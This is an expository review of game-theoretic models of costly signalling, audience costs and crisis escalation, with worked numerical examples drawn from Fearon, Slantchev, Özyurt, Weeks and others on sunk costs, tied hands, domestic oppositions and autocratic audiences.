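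Reversing the rule, so that the low-resolve defender pays, can then save money. If the chance of high resolve were 80%, the rule above would cost 0.8 on average, and the reversed rule only 0.2. Sawada and colleagues show that the less likely type should take the costly action, so spending money becomes a sign of low resolve once high resolve is more likely than not. A challenger used to ordinary costly signals would conclude the opposite, so the scheme also depends on the challenger knowing the rule.

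Their proof that the best rule reveals the type completely requires challengers' valuations to vary, so that each increase in the belief that the defender has high resolve deters a few more kinds of challenger. It also requires the defender's payoff to rise at an increasing rate as that belief grows, which holds, for instance, if the valuations are spread evenly over a wide enough range. The base game has only one kind of challenger, and the defender's payoff jumps when the belief reaches 6/7, so a slightly dishonest rule does better than full revelation. If one low-resolve defender in nine also took the high-resolve action, the challenger would still have reason to stay out, and the defender would expect about 42.7 before subtracting the tiny cost of signalling.

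| Signal | War, all challengers deterrable | Defender expects | War, one in five undeterrable | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 8 | 40% | 8 |
| Cheapest separating sunk cost | 0% | 24 | 8% | 20.8 |
| Audience cost of 5 | 36% | 11.6 | 36% | 11.6 |
| Audience cost of 15 | 0% | 64 | 20% | 51.6 |
| Binding rule that reveals the type | 0% | about 40 | 8% | about 33 |

The ranking in the table agrees with the paper's general results. A sufficiently large audience cost is best for the defender, even compared with a binding rule. When audience costs are too small to stop bluffing, the rule is better for the defender and leads to fewer wars.

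Sawada and colleagues also find that being able to create a larger audience cost can hurt the defender. If the challenger already thinks the defender is likely to have high resolve, both high- and low-resolve defenders make the strongest threat available, because anything weaker would suggest low resolve. A moderate increase in the maximum audience cost then deters no additional challengers, and the low-resolve defender incurs a larger cost whenever an undeterrable challenger attacks.

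### Could a law or a machine enforce the rule?

The proposal works only if the state cannot break its rule, and the temptation to break it would be strong. In the example, a low-resolve defender could send a signal that costs 1, appear resolute and keep a prize worth 40. An ordinary sunk cost removes that temptation by being large, but the rule does not remove it. If low-resolve governments broke the rule more than one time in nine, the challenger would attack regardless of the signal and the risk of war would return to 40%. Sawada and colleagues leave this kind of imperfect commitment to future work.

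They suggest that legislation could supply the commitment and point to existing systems of planned responses. The American DEFCON scale ties levels of alert to set military preparations, and a federal regulation on graduated mobilisation describes such planning as part of deterrence. These examples show that governments can attach visible, costly actions to a schedule, but not that they will give up control over where on the schedule they stand. At one point during the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised against lowering the alert that day because the Soviet Union would notice. He was choosing the level for its effect on the adversary, and a binding rule would have to remove that discretion.

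A law would also need some test of resolve. If it used facts that everyone can see, such as whether the attacked country is a treaty ally, the challenger could check them itself and would learn nothing more from the signal. If it used the government's private judgement, only the government would know whether it had obeyed. The law would therefore have to use information that an independent domestic body can inspect but a foreign adversary can't, which seems a narrow basis for so much trust.

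American law on covert action shows how such duties can weaken. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a president must report these operations to Congress, but may limit the report to eight leaders in extraordinary circumstances. The president may also sometimes delay the report, as long as it is "timely", which the statute doesn't define. Patell and Guest think these exceptions could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

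Automation might remove some of this discretion. Sawada and colleagues imagine systems that assess resolve and issue warnings or expend ammunition without human approval, and they cite work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz as evidence that people see automated nuclear systems as a form of commitment. But being seen as committed to a strike does not necessarily mean being trusted to report one's own weakness. A machine needs data on resolve, which its operator may be able to falsify. The adversary would also have to verify that the machine follows the published rule and that no one can override it. Patell and Guest raise both problems for automated restraints on weapons.

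Penalties that take effect automatically have some precedent. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a complaint of serious non-compliance set a deadline, after which United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council had voted to keep them lifted. But the trigger was another government's accusation, so the process didn't rely on Iran to announce its intentions. It is much harder to build such a rule around something that only the state facing the penalty can observe.

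### Costs that continue and costs that come back

Few real signals are purely a sunk cost or purely tied hands. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) separates two features that Fearon's categories combine: whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the final cost depends on the sender's later actions. Together, these two distinctions give four kinds of cost.

| | Final cost is the same whatever the sender does | Final cost depends on what the sender does |
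|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost: building a nuclear base in an ally's territory | Reducible cost: building bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes |
| Paid later | Installment cost: maintaining the base for years | Tied hands: a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon |

Building a base is a sunk cost, but maintaining it is an installment cost, and Quek roughly estimates the upkeep of a NATO nuclear base at $260 million a year. On the day a state announces a base, it has sunk no costs, so the adversary has to judge whether the state will keep paying. The adversary can safely assume it will if the base can't easily be dismantled. Otherwise, the installments create their own commitment problem, and the state may need to tie its hands to make the promised payments believable.

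Reducible costs change the decision to fight without changing the odds of winning. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in 1962, he also announced the evacuation of military families from the American base at Guantanamo. The evacuation did little for American fighting strength, but it made a war less costly for the United States. Quek adds that shortly before Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement, he received a Soviet intelligence report that American hospitals were preparing for casualties. Other alarming reports arrived at the same time, so we can't tell how much this one mattered.

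The appendix to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* models this as a payment, some share of which the sender recovers if it fights. In the base game with only deterrable challengers, suppose the defender pays 15 and recovers all of it in a war. After paying, the low-resolve defender gets −15 from yielding and −10 from fighting, so it fights. Both types pay, the challenger stays out, and the defender expects 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 25 = 49. An audience cost of 15 also committed the low-resolve defender to fight, but there the defender expected 64. The payoff is 15 lower here because the defender pays for shelters and recovers nothing when the challenger stays out.

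### When the signal also changes the odds

Mobilising troops is a poor example of a sunk cost, although it is the standard one. Fearon noted in 1997 that such spending should raise the chance of winning, but his model left this out. Slantchev's 2005 article includes this effect. In his model, mobilisation costs money whatever happens, but it also raises the mobilising side's odds of victory, which ties its hands by making fighting more attractive relative to backing down.

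Mobilising also makes war worse for the opponent, which an audience cost can't do. Suppose that in the base game the defender can spend 20 to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 80%. War is then worth 0.8 × 40 − 30 = 2 to the low-resolve defender, not counting the 20 already spent, so it would fight. For the challenger that values the prize at 100, the value of war falls from 10 to 0.2 × 100 − 40 = −20. That challenger would have attacked whatever the audience cost, but now it stays out. Both types of defender mobilise, there is no war, and the defender's expected payoff is 44.

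In Slantchev's model, both sides choose how much to mobilise. The defender moves first, without knowing how much the challenger values the territory on a scale from 0 to 1. In one numerical example, war is costly for the challenger and the defender mobilises only a little. Challengers that value the territory above 0.33 then mobilise heavily, and the defender gives in. Those between 0.33 and 0.42 are bluffing, since they would back down if the defender resisted. After seeing the mobilisation, the defender knows there is a 13% chance that the challenger is bluffing, but resisting would carry an 87% chance of war against a much larger force.

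The high-valuation challengers could mobilise further to distinguish themselves, so this bluffing does not depend on an arbitrary limit on the signal. They don't mobilise further because they already have what they want and more troops would cost more money. Slantchev shows that the intuitive criterion and stricter tests of the same kind do not eliminate these bluffs.

In his second example, war does the challenger little harm. The defender mobilises more, and war breaks out in 19% of cases. Challengers who place a low value on the territory stay out, and those who value it most mobilise enough to make the defender concede. Those in between go to war, because they value the territory enough to fight for it but not enough to build an overwhelming force. Their smaller mobilisations reveal exactly how much they value it, but war still follows. So a clear signal of resolve doesn't guarantee peace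 when both sides are committed to fighting, and a bigger build-up can be a better sign of peace than a smaller one.

### When the government changes

All these models assume that the sender's type stays fixed throughout the game. Patell and Guest question that assumption in a setting where the sender wants to prove restraint. They ask how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage from powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that the rivals have no reason to attack before it gains that advantage.

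Sunk costs cannot signal restraint there, even if types are fixed. Suppose the United States would lose 10 from a preventive attack, and an aggressive American government would gain 30 from exploiting its advantage later. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of at most 10 to avoid the attack, while an aggressive one would accept up to 40. Any sunk cost too large for the aggressive government would therefore also be too large for the restrained one. The base game had a separating range of 40 to 80 only because the type with something good to reveal also gained more from being believed.

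A government's type can also change after it signals, because elections bring in new leaders and leaders in office change their minds. In Patell and Guest's model, a restrained government becomes aggressive with probability p before it can use its advantage. If its rival would lose V from that aggression and c from attacking first, the rival waits only when pV is no greater than c. If V is 100 and c is 10, the rival waits only when the chance of a change is at most 10%, however convincing the original signal was.

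Patell and Guest present this as a way for their tied-hands solution to break down, but the calculation doesn't fit that solution. In that solution, both types send the signal and the penalty for aggression is at least as large as the aggressive government's gain, so a restrained government that turned aggressive would still hold back. The danger returns only if the new government would gain more from aggression than the penalty would take away, or could escape the penalty. The calculation fits a signal that reveals the present government's type but doesn't bind its successor.

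The base game has the same weakness. A sunk cost of 40 convinces the challenger that the current defender has high resolve, but the challenger still attacks if there is more than one chance in seven that a low-resolve government will replace that defender before the attack. An audience cost of 15 would still apply after the change of government if the public held the new leader to the old leader's threat, but the public may not punish a successor for dropping a threat that the old leader made.

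If installment costs are large enough to deter a government with low resolve, each new payment is evidence of the current government's resolve. This gives them an advantage over a single payment, which can't provide new evidence after a change of government. The advantage holds even though a new government can stop funding a foreign base, which is why Quek sees a commitment problem in installment costs.

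## How do audience costs change an escalating crisis?

Each signal in the base game was a single act with a fixed cost. In a real crisis, leaders often make one threat after another, and backing down tends to become more embarrassing as the dispute goes on. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled such a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to back down while the audience costs of backing down rise.

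At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate (stay in the dispute). If either side attacks, there is a war. If one side backs down, it incurs an audience cost and the other gets the prize. Each side knows how much war is worth to itself but can only estimate its worth to the opponent. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, restates the game in a form that is easy to work with, where the audience cost starts at zero and grows by a fixed amount per step. Losing the prize is worth 0, before any audience cost.

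### How leaders lock themselves in

Suppose war is worth −10 to a leader whose audience cost for backing down grows by 2 with each step of escalation. After three steps the audience cost is 6, so the leader would still rather back down than fight. After five steps it is 10, which makes backing down as bad as war, and from then on the leader is locked in. If the audience cost grew by only 1 per step, lock-in would take ten steps.

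Lock-in can decide a dispute without escalation if both sides foresee it. Suppose war is worth −10 to both sides, and each step of escalation adds 2 to the challenger's audience cost and 1 to the defender's. Once five steps have passed, the challenger will never retreat, but the defender would still rather retreat than fight. Since the defender will have to give in by then, and waiting only increases its audience cost, it gives in at the start. The challenger gets the prize because its audience cost would have locked it in sooner.

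### What each side learns by waiting

Now suppose neither side knows the other's cost of war. Each values the prize at 10, and each side's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 15. Audience costs still grow by 2 for the challenger and 1 for the defender.

Consider a challenger that is bluffing after t steps. Backing down now would cost it 2t. If it waits a moment longer and the defender gives in, it wins 10 and avoids the 2t, a gain of 10 + 2t. If the defender holds out, the price of retreat rises at a rate of 2 a step. The challenger is willing either to wait or to quit only if the gain and the loss balance, so defenders must be dropping out at a rate of

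2 / (10 + 2t) per step.

By the same reasoning, challengers must drop out at a rate of 1 / (10 + t). Each side's rate depends on its opponent's audience cost, because its rate has to keep the opponent indifferent. Both rates fall over time because a bluffer has more to gain from the other side's surrender as the accumulated cost grows, so a smaller chance of surrender is enough to keep the bluffer in the crisis.

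After t steps, these rates leave 10 / (10 + t) of the challengers and 10 / (10 + 2t) of the defenders that were still in the crisis after its first moment. The bluffing ends at a horizon, the time after which neither side will retreat. With these numbers it comes at step 5:

- A challenger is locked in by then if its cost of war is below 10, which is true of two-thirds of challengers. The drop-out rate leaves 10/15, also two-thirds, so every bluffer has gone.
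- A defender is locked in if its cost of war is below 5, which is true of only one-third of defenders. The drop-out rate alone would leave half of them. A third of all defenders therefore concede at the very start, and half of the remaining two-thirds drop out later.

Staying in the crisis is therefore evidence of resolve, because some of the weaker types have already left. Bayes' rule gives each side's estimate of the chance that its opponent will never back down:

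| Time | Challenger will never back down | Defender will never back down |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 67% | 33% |
| Just after the start | 67% | 50% |
| Step 2 | 80% | 70% |
| Step 4 | 93% | 90% |
| Step 5 | 100% | 100% |

Leaders who are locked in early don't attack right away. A challenger with a cost of war of 4 is locked in after two steps, but it waits because the defender may still give in. It attacks at step 5, when it knows that the defender won't. Overall, the defender backs down in about 62% of cases, the challenger backs down in 16%, and the other 22% end in war.

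Some of these wars happen because the sides learn too late that their opponent will fight. A defender whose cost of war is 4 would have conceded at the start, when conceding carried no audience cost, if it had known that the challenger would fight. By the time it is certain, retreating carries an audience cost of 5, so it prefers war.

This calculation assumes that the two sides will never face another crisis. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) uses a model in which disputes can recur, so a government may accept a large audience cost today if it expects the peace that follows to last. Such a government could still retreat after the point at which Fearon's leaders would be locked in.

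### Who backs down

Fearon predicted that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. In the example, both sides have the same range of costs of war, but the challenger's audience cost grows twice as fast. By the horizon, audience costs have locked in twice as many challenger types as defender types.

The second prediction is that military strength and interests that everyone can observe have no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis has begun. For example, suppose both sides' audience costs grow by 2 a step, and everyone knows that the defender is weaker. The challenger's cost of war lies between 0 and 20, and the defender's between 0 and 40. The horizon is again step 5, and the defender concedes at the start half the time. If it doesn't, the two sides back down at the same rate. Each is the first to back down in 37.5% of these longer crises, and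 the other 25% end in war.

The defender's weakness still matters a great deal, because the defender loses half of all disputes immediately. But the defenders that remain are tougher than average, which exactly offsets the weakness everyone could see beforehand. A historian who studied only long crises would therefore find no relation between visible strength and success.

In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, Fearon (2002) explored this kind of self-selection further and argued that the most credible warnings can also be the ones most likely to fail. The base game can show how. As before, four in five challengers value the prize at 60 and can be deterred, and the fifth values it at 100 and can't. We now add an opening challenge that costs the challenger 10 if it later withdraws, and only high-resolve defenders answer with a warning, which the challenger believes. If the chance of high resolve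 is 40%, every challenger makes a challenge, and the warning deters four in five of those who receive it. If the chance is 90%, only the undeterrable challengers think a challenge is worth making, so the warning never works, although it is just as believable as before.

The exact cancellation in the war of attrition does not carry over to every model. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) analyses a crisis with four decisions: whether the challenger makes a threat, whether the defender mobilises in response, whether the challenger then acts on its threat, and whether the defender fights if it does. In this model, warnings should fail more often when the defender has visibly strong interests, because only determined challengers will have threatened it. They should succeed more often when the defender has visibly superior forces, because challengers will have picked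 issues on which the defender's interest seemed doubtful, and will learn something new from a strong warning. Fearon found some support for both predictions in 58 historical crises.

### Are democracies' audience costs larger?

Fearon's result is about states with larger audience costs. To apply it to democracies, he had to assume that their leaders face larger costs than autocrats do. This assumption is plausible because voters can remove a leader more easily than an autocrat's subjects can. Fearon inferred that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly, and that this might reduce the fear between two democracies when each arms to protect itself.

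Audience costs also depend on how severely a leader would be punished, not just how easily. Tarar and Leventoğlu report in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (2008) Joanne Gowa's objection that autocrats may be less likely to face punishment but can suffer far worse, including prison or death. Weeks argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that scholars have underestimated how far domestic groups can hold autocrats to account. The cost depends partly on whether those groups can and will coordinate against the leader, and partly on whether they disapprove of backing down. By her account, a dictator surrounded by powerful colleagues could make a credible public threat, while one who has eliminated all rivals might not be able to.

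Even if democracies have larger audience costs, the bare model gives little reason to expect peace between them. If both states' audience costs in the first example grew twice as fast, the horizon would come after two and a half steps instead of five. The chances of retreat and war would stay the same, because only the accumulated cost affects the leaders' choices. The two states would learn about each other sooner but would still fight 22% of the time. In the model, a state gains an advantage from having a larger audience cost than its opponent, so two democracies facing each other can't both have that advantage.

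### When faster growth is a handicap

Özyurt notes that leaders seldom seem to use audience costs. President George H. W. Bush made explicit threats over Kuwait in 1990, but he and President Clinton stayed vague about Bosnia. Özyurt's explanation is that a greater ability to generate audience costs can hurt a state.

The argument keeps Fearon's game but changes the types. A resolved leader never backs down, whatever war would cost, perhaps because domestic politics would block any concession. A flexible leader will bluff or retreat as it suits. Let z be the chance that a side is resolved, v the value of the prize, and w a flexible leader's cost of war, all the same for both sides. Özyurt proves that the side whose audience cost grows faster has the advantage if and only if

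v / w > z / (1 − z).

If the prize and the cost of war are both 10, faster-growing audience costs help a state only when z is below one-half. Suppose first that z is 20%, and that audience costs again grow by 2 per step for the challenger and 1 for the defender. The challenger locks in at step 5. At the given drop-out rate, half the defenders would still remain by then, but only a fifth are resolved, so 60% of defenders concede at the start. The challenger benefits from its faster-growing costs, as in Fearon's account.

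If z is two-thirds, reputation decides the crisis before either side locks in. Because the challenger's audience costs rise faster, defenders have to drop out faster to keep a flexible challenger in the crisis. After two and a half steps, only the resolved two-thirds of defenders remain, so the challenger knows that it faces a resolved one. Challengers drop out more slowly and would need five steps to prove the same thing. Since the defender would prove its resolve first, one challenger in six, always a flexible one, gives up at the start. This gives the defender the advantage, even though it has the weaker audience.

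Özyurt attributes the reversal to leaders who are resolved regardless of the cost of war, and argues that it can't happen in Fearon's version. The second claim seems too strong. The same arithmetic would apply to Fearon's types if two-thirds of the governments on each side found war almost costless and the rest had a cost of war close to 10. The reversal seems to need only a large enough group of leaders who will fight over almost anything.

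A high audience cost is still useful if it exists from the beginning. Özyurt finds that when both sides' costs grow at the same rate, the side whose cost starts higher always has the advantage. Özyurt suggests that spending on mobilising troops could provide this head start. But in the model, only a leader who retreats incurs the audience cost, so a solemn public pledge on the first day is a better example than mobilisation spending, which is sunk whether or not the leader retreats.

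### Smaller costs and prizes that can be shared

Fearon's horizon depends on audience costs that keep growing. If they never exceed 5, a leader for whom war is worth −10 will never be locked in, however long the crisis lasts. *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (Kurizaki and Whang, 2015) uses a game with a fixed audience cost. According to Sawada and colleagues' summary of its equilibria, the types act differently when the cost is large, but as it shrinks, the weaker type starts to bluff some of the time and eventually always acts like the stronger one.

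Small audience costs may still prevent wars in another way if the sides can divide the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each side. War is worth 50 to a high-resolve challenger, 20 to a low-resolve one and 40 to the defender, who thinks there is a 60% chance of high resolve and can make one offer. Both types would accept 50, which would leave the defender with 50. Only the low-resolve type would accept 20, but offering it gives the defender 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56 on average. The defender therefore offers 20, and war follows 60% of the time.

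Now suppose both types of challenger first declare in public that they will accept no less than 40, and that breaking this promise would lower their payoff by 20. The low-resolve challenger would now rather fight than accept 39. The low offer therefore rises to 40, which is worth only 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48 to the defender. The defender now does better by offering 50, which both types accept, so there is no war. Because both types make the same declaration, the defender learns nothing from it about the challenger's type, but it still prevents the war.

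Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008) describe this mechanism and also explain why a high-resolve challenger can't do better by proving its resolve. If a demand for 55 convinced the defender that the challenger had high resolve, the defender would grant it, so the low-resolve type would make the same demand. The high-resolve type can discourage imitation only by committing to more than 60, the most that the defender would give up to avoid war. No deal is then acceptable to both sides, and they fight even though they have full information about each other. Tarar and Leventoğlu conclude that public commitments are mainly a tool of coercion, and that earlier models exaggerated their value as signals by treating the prize as indivisible.

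*Public Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoğlu 2009) showed that public commitments give a side leverage even when neither side has private information. *Limited Audience Costs in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu 2013) found that audience costs can make war less likely even when they are too small to create a new commitment to fight. These results make audience costs relevant to more crises than Fearon's mechanism does, but they weaken the claim that audience costs help by revealing resolve.

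### Threats made in private

Governments often threaten each other privately, even though audience costs should make public threats more believable. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) explains this with a model in which the side that receives the threat also has a domestic audience. A public threat makes it harder for the sender to back down, but it also makes yielding more humiliating for the other side.

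The low-resolve defender from the base game can illustrate the trade-off. It values the prize at 40, and war is worth −10 to it. If it resists a threat that has probability r of being genuine, it can expect

40 − 50r.

If the threat is private, the defender's payoff from yielding is 0, and it yields once r, the probability it assigns to the threat being genuine, exceeds 80%. If the threat is public and humiliation at home lowers that payoff to −8, the defender yields only once r exceeds 96%. A private threat that the defender mostly believes can therefore work as well as a public one that it believes completely. If the humiliation lowered the payoff below −10, the defender would fight even when certain that the threat was genuine, and going public would cause a war that a private message could have avoided.

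Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the dispute between the United States and Britain over Alaska's border with Canada. He accepts that private threats are less informative than public ones. Private threats can still succeed because the other side needs less convincing when it can back down in private.

Private messages may also be more informative than this account allows. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* describes how Germany told Russia its position through diplomatic channels, in noncommittal language and without staking the government's reputation at home. Trager argues that Russia still learned something from the message, because even a private threat risks provoking preparations against its sender. Most theories of signalling imply that Russia should have learned nothing.

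## Why would anyone at home punish a leader for backing down?

So far, the modeller has simply assumed every audience cost, but it isn't obvious why voters would impose one. Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, quote the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, who objects that anyone who has played poker knows bluffing can be sensible, and asks why voters would punish a leader who gets caught. Voters might even be grateful to a leader who backed out of a bad war.

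Fearon argued in 1994 that citizens would want a "wage contract" that penalized leaders for escalating and then retreating, because the penalty makes their threats more believable abroad. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, replies that wanting a commitment doesn't make it credible. If it did, leaders could just promise to resign after a retreat. Once the crisis is over, the threat has already worked or failed, so voters need some other reason to carry out the punishment.

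If leaders and voters have the same goals, the leader does what the voters would have done, and the voters have nothing to punish. If the leader cares more about the dispute than voters do, they will punish escalation and war, which makes threats less believable. Slantchev thinks this case is more common than the reverse. He doubts that Saddam Hussein took American threats seriously before the 2003 invasion, given the opposition to war in the United States. He therefore looks for an explanation in what voters don't know about their leaders.

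### Retreat as evidence of incompetence

*International Crises and Domestic Politics* (Smith 1998) was the first paper to derive audience costs from voters' judgments of a leader's ability. In its model, ability affects how a crisis turns out, so voters treat the outcome as evidence of ability.

Suppose half of all leaders are competent, and a war would go well for 80% of competent leaders and 40% of incompetent ones. Each leader knows in advance how a war would go, and carries out a threat only if the war would go well. Competent leaders then make up only a quarter of those who retreat. An untested replacement has an even chance of being competent, so voters gain by replacing a leader who retreats, even if they never committed themselves to doing so and are glad to have avoided the war.

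Smith concludes that only the least competent leaders make false promises. Slantchev objects that in the informative equilibrium of Smith's model, less competent leaders make no threats, so nobody backs down from one. Bayes' rule then can't determine what voters should believe about a leader who backs down, and Smith has to assume that they would believe the worst. The model also makes bluffing a mistake from the start. In Fearon's war of attrition, bluffing can be the best strategy, and a failed bluff need not reflect badly on the leader.

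### An opposition that can confirm or expose a threat

*Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (Schultz 1998) adds an opposition party to the crisis bargaining game. The government and the opposition each declare whether they support using force, the rival state learns from both declarations, and voters later judge both parties by the result. The opposition has reason to support a threat it expects to succeed and can gain votes by opposing one it expects to fail.

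The opposition's support can make a threat credible even if no one punishes the government for backing down. In the base game, suppose the defender's government always threatens to fight, and the opposition knows whether it would. The opposition supports every high-resolve government and no more than one low-resolve government in nine. When the opposition supports the threat, the challenger's belief that it faces high resolve rises to at least 6/7, so it stays out. The government has given up nothing and can still back down. When the opposition dissents, the challenger knows that the threat is a bluff and attacks.

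In *Politics at the Water's Edge*, Ramsay also finds that an opposition can credibly reveal a government's private information because democratic parties compete in public. Shea, Teo and Levy (2014) argue in *Opposition Politics and International Crises* that an opposition that controls political resources can limit the government's options as well as send signals.

Slantchev questions why voters would blame an opposition for criticizing a policy that turned out well, when the opposition had no part in that policy. If voters care only about who would govern better next, the opposition always wants them to think the government's policy is bad, so voters learn nothing from its criticism.

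He uses his own model to ask when voters could learn from politicians anyway. Competent leaders choose good policies more often than incompetent ones. The leader and the opposition can see whether the current policy is good, but voters can't. The leader either drops the policy or continues it. If the leader continues it, the opposition either endorses or criticizes it. The leader can repress a critical opposition, which lowers the leader's own payoff and cancels the election. Citizens can then act only by revolting, which lowers their payoff. Before citizens decide, they see a media report that is right more often than wrong.

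The result depends on the cost of repression:

- If repression is cheap, the leader would silence any critic, so the opposition endorses every policy.
- If repression is very expensive, the opposition can safely say anything, so voters ignore it.
- If the cost is in between, a leader with a good policy will pay it, because the policy's success suggests that the leader is competent and will govern well. A leader with a bad policy won't pay. The opposition therefore criticizes only bad policies, and voters can believe it.

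Slantchev infers that audience costs should be highest in partly repressive regimes. But the necessary range is narrow, covering less than a tenth of the possible costs even in the best case of his numerical example.

Voters in a democracy must rely mainly on the media. In the model, a popular leader always continues a bad policy when media reports are poor, but moderately better reports cut the chance of continuing it to about 25%. The model implies that audience costs should be larger in democracies with freer media, and that popular leaders should find it harder to create them. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* also identifies a free press as an important influence on audience costs.

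Slantchev leaves out the foreign rival and counts a sensible bluff as a good policy. Voters in his model punish a leader for a bad policy, so they punish a retreat only if it amounts to an admission that the policy was bad, whereas the penalty in Fearon's model applies to every retreat.

### Choosing a rule in advance

Ashworth and Ramsay work out which version of Fearon's wage contract citizens should want. In their model, a country called Home can keep the current division of a resource or demand more. If it demands more, a country called Foreign can offer a new division or fight. If Foreign makes an offer, Home's leader accepts it or fights. Only Home's leader has private information about Home's chance of winning, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

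Suppose Home starts with 40% of the resource, and war costs each country the equivalent of 10% of it. Home's leader feels only half of Home's cost, and values staying in office as much as the whole resource. If nothing the leader does affects the chance of staying in office, Foreign never offers more than the 40% Home already has. A better offer would tempt even the weakest leaders to start a crisis, which would make Foreign unwilling to offer it. War occurs 55% of the time.

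Citizens can do better by sometimes removing a leader who settles. Under the best rule, a leader who starts no crisis always stays in office, one who settles stays 80% of the time, and one who fights stays 75% of the time. In equilibrium, leaders with less than a 50% chance of victory don't start a crisis. Foreign knows that those who do are stronger, so it offers 60%. Only leaders with more than a 70% chance of victory reject this offer, so the probability of war falls to 30%.

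If war costs Home 50% and Foreign 20%, the best rule changes:

| Costs of war | Stays in office after no crisis | After settling | After fighting | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for each country | 100% | 80% | 75% | 30% |
| 50% for Home, 20% for Foreign | 100% | 60% | 65% | 0% |

In Ashworth and Ramsay's model, citizens should always treat a leader worse for starting a crisis and then settling than for never starting one. They should punish settling more than fighting only if war is costly enough. In that case no leader fights in equilibrium, so historians could never compare the two punishments directly. Ashworth and Ramsay also consider voters who can see the terms of a settlement. These voters do best by removing any leader who accepts too little. The foreign state then offers enough to prevent the removal, so the threat works and voters never have to carry it out.

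These citizens punish a leader for settling because punishment improves the offers their country receives, not because they value consistency. But the model assumes that they follow this rule, and Slantchev objected to Fearon's model for the same reason. They lose nothing by following it here, because both possible leaders are equally good for them after the crisis. If they came to prefer one leader even slightly, they would have reason to ignore the rule.

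### Voters who feel let down

Acharya and Grillo (2019), in *A Behavioral Foundation for Audience Costs*, suggest a psychological explanation. In their model, voters compare the outcome with a reference point that depends on what they expected, and they are more likely to replace a leader who leaves them below it. Starting a challenge can raise voters' expectations, so a retreat may disappoint them even if it leaves the country no worse off than before.

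In the base game, the challenger gets 60 from taking the prize, −10 from war and 0 from staying out. If its voters expect the prize or a war with equal probability, their reference point is the average, 25, and a retreat that leaves them with 0 disappoints them. The same retreat is a relief if they were certain of war, because their reference point is then −10. Acharya and Grillo also find that backing down can help or hurt a leader. The reference point is part of the equilibrium, so voters' expectations must include the chance that the leader will retreat.

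### Punishing inconsistency and punishing belligerence

Voters may dislike a retreat because the leader broke a promise, or because they didn't want the threat in the first place. Ashworth and Ramsay credit a 2016 experimental study by Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger with separating these two reactions. The inconsistency cost is the penalty leaders face for failing to do what they said, and the belligerence cost is the penalty for getting involved in a conflict at all.

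An inconsistency cost of 15 for backing down commits a leader to fight when war is worth −10, as the audience cost of 15 did in the base game. If voters also impose a belligerence cost of 8 for going to war, war is worth −18 and retreating is worth −15, so the leader retreats despite the inconsistency cost.

If the cost of 8 applied to making the threat instead, it would discourage the leader from threatening but would not affect the later choice between fighting and retreating, because the leader would lose the 8 either way. A survey that compared a leader who threatened and retreated with one who stayed out would find a total penalty of 23, although only 15 of it gives the leader a reason to fight. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, make the related point that judging whether a threat is credible requires comparing the political cost of retreat with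 the political cost of war.

### Which autocrats have an audience

In Weeks's *Autocratic Audience Costs*, the senior officials, officers or relatives whose support a ruler needs take the place of voters. Audience costs then depend on whether these insiders can and will act together against the ruler, and on whether they disapprove of backing down. Foreign governments must also be able to see that the insiders could remove the ruler.

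Insiders face a coordination problem. Each would join a plot that was going to succeed, but anyone who acts alone risks prison or death. They can solve this by talking to each other, unless the ruler controls the secret police. The officials who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the support of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, which he didn't personally control. Insiders also need to expect that they will survive the ruler's fall before they join a plot. Nearly all of Khrushchev's senior colleagues kept their posts, but rulers such as Saddam Hussein filled high office with relatives and loyalists who could expect to fall with them.

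Weeks argues that insiders might punish a retreat to restore the country's reputation by replacing the leader who damaged it, or because the retreat suggests incompetence. She sees no theoretical reason why autocratic insiders would care less about reputation or competence than voters do. Foreign governments only need to know that the ruler is vulnerable, and they can learn this from how earlier rulers lost power.

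| Regime | Can the audience act together? | Can foreigners tell? | Audience costs expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established democracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stable single-party or military regime | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monarchy run by a ruling family | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Personal dictatorship, or a monarch who rules alone | No | Yes | No |
| New democracy or recently changed autocracy | Varies | No | Few |

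Weeks found support for this grouping in the record of military disputes. She gives the press less importance than Slantchev does, because party bosses and generals already know when their ruler has made a threat and retreated. Both writers cite the Argentine junta that ruled from 1976 to 1983. Weeks uses it as an example of officers holding their leader to account, and notes that they removed three incumbents. Slantchev classes it as a mixed regime and stresses the public anger when newspapers reported the 1982 Falklands surrender. Both accounts can explain why the junta's leader fell after that defeat, so the case doesn't help us choose between them.

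There is still reason to expect domestic constraints to differ between democracies and autocracies. A junta may be able to remove its leader, but it has no legal opposition whose freely given support could show that a threat is genuine. Schultz's mechanism could therefore give democracies an advantage even if audience costs were equal everywhere.

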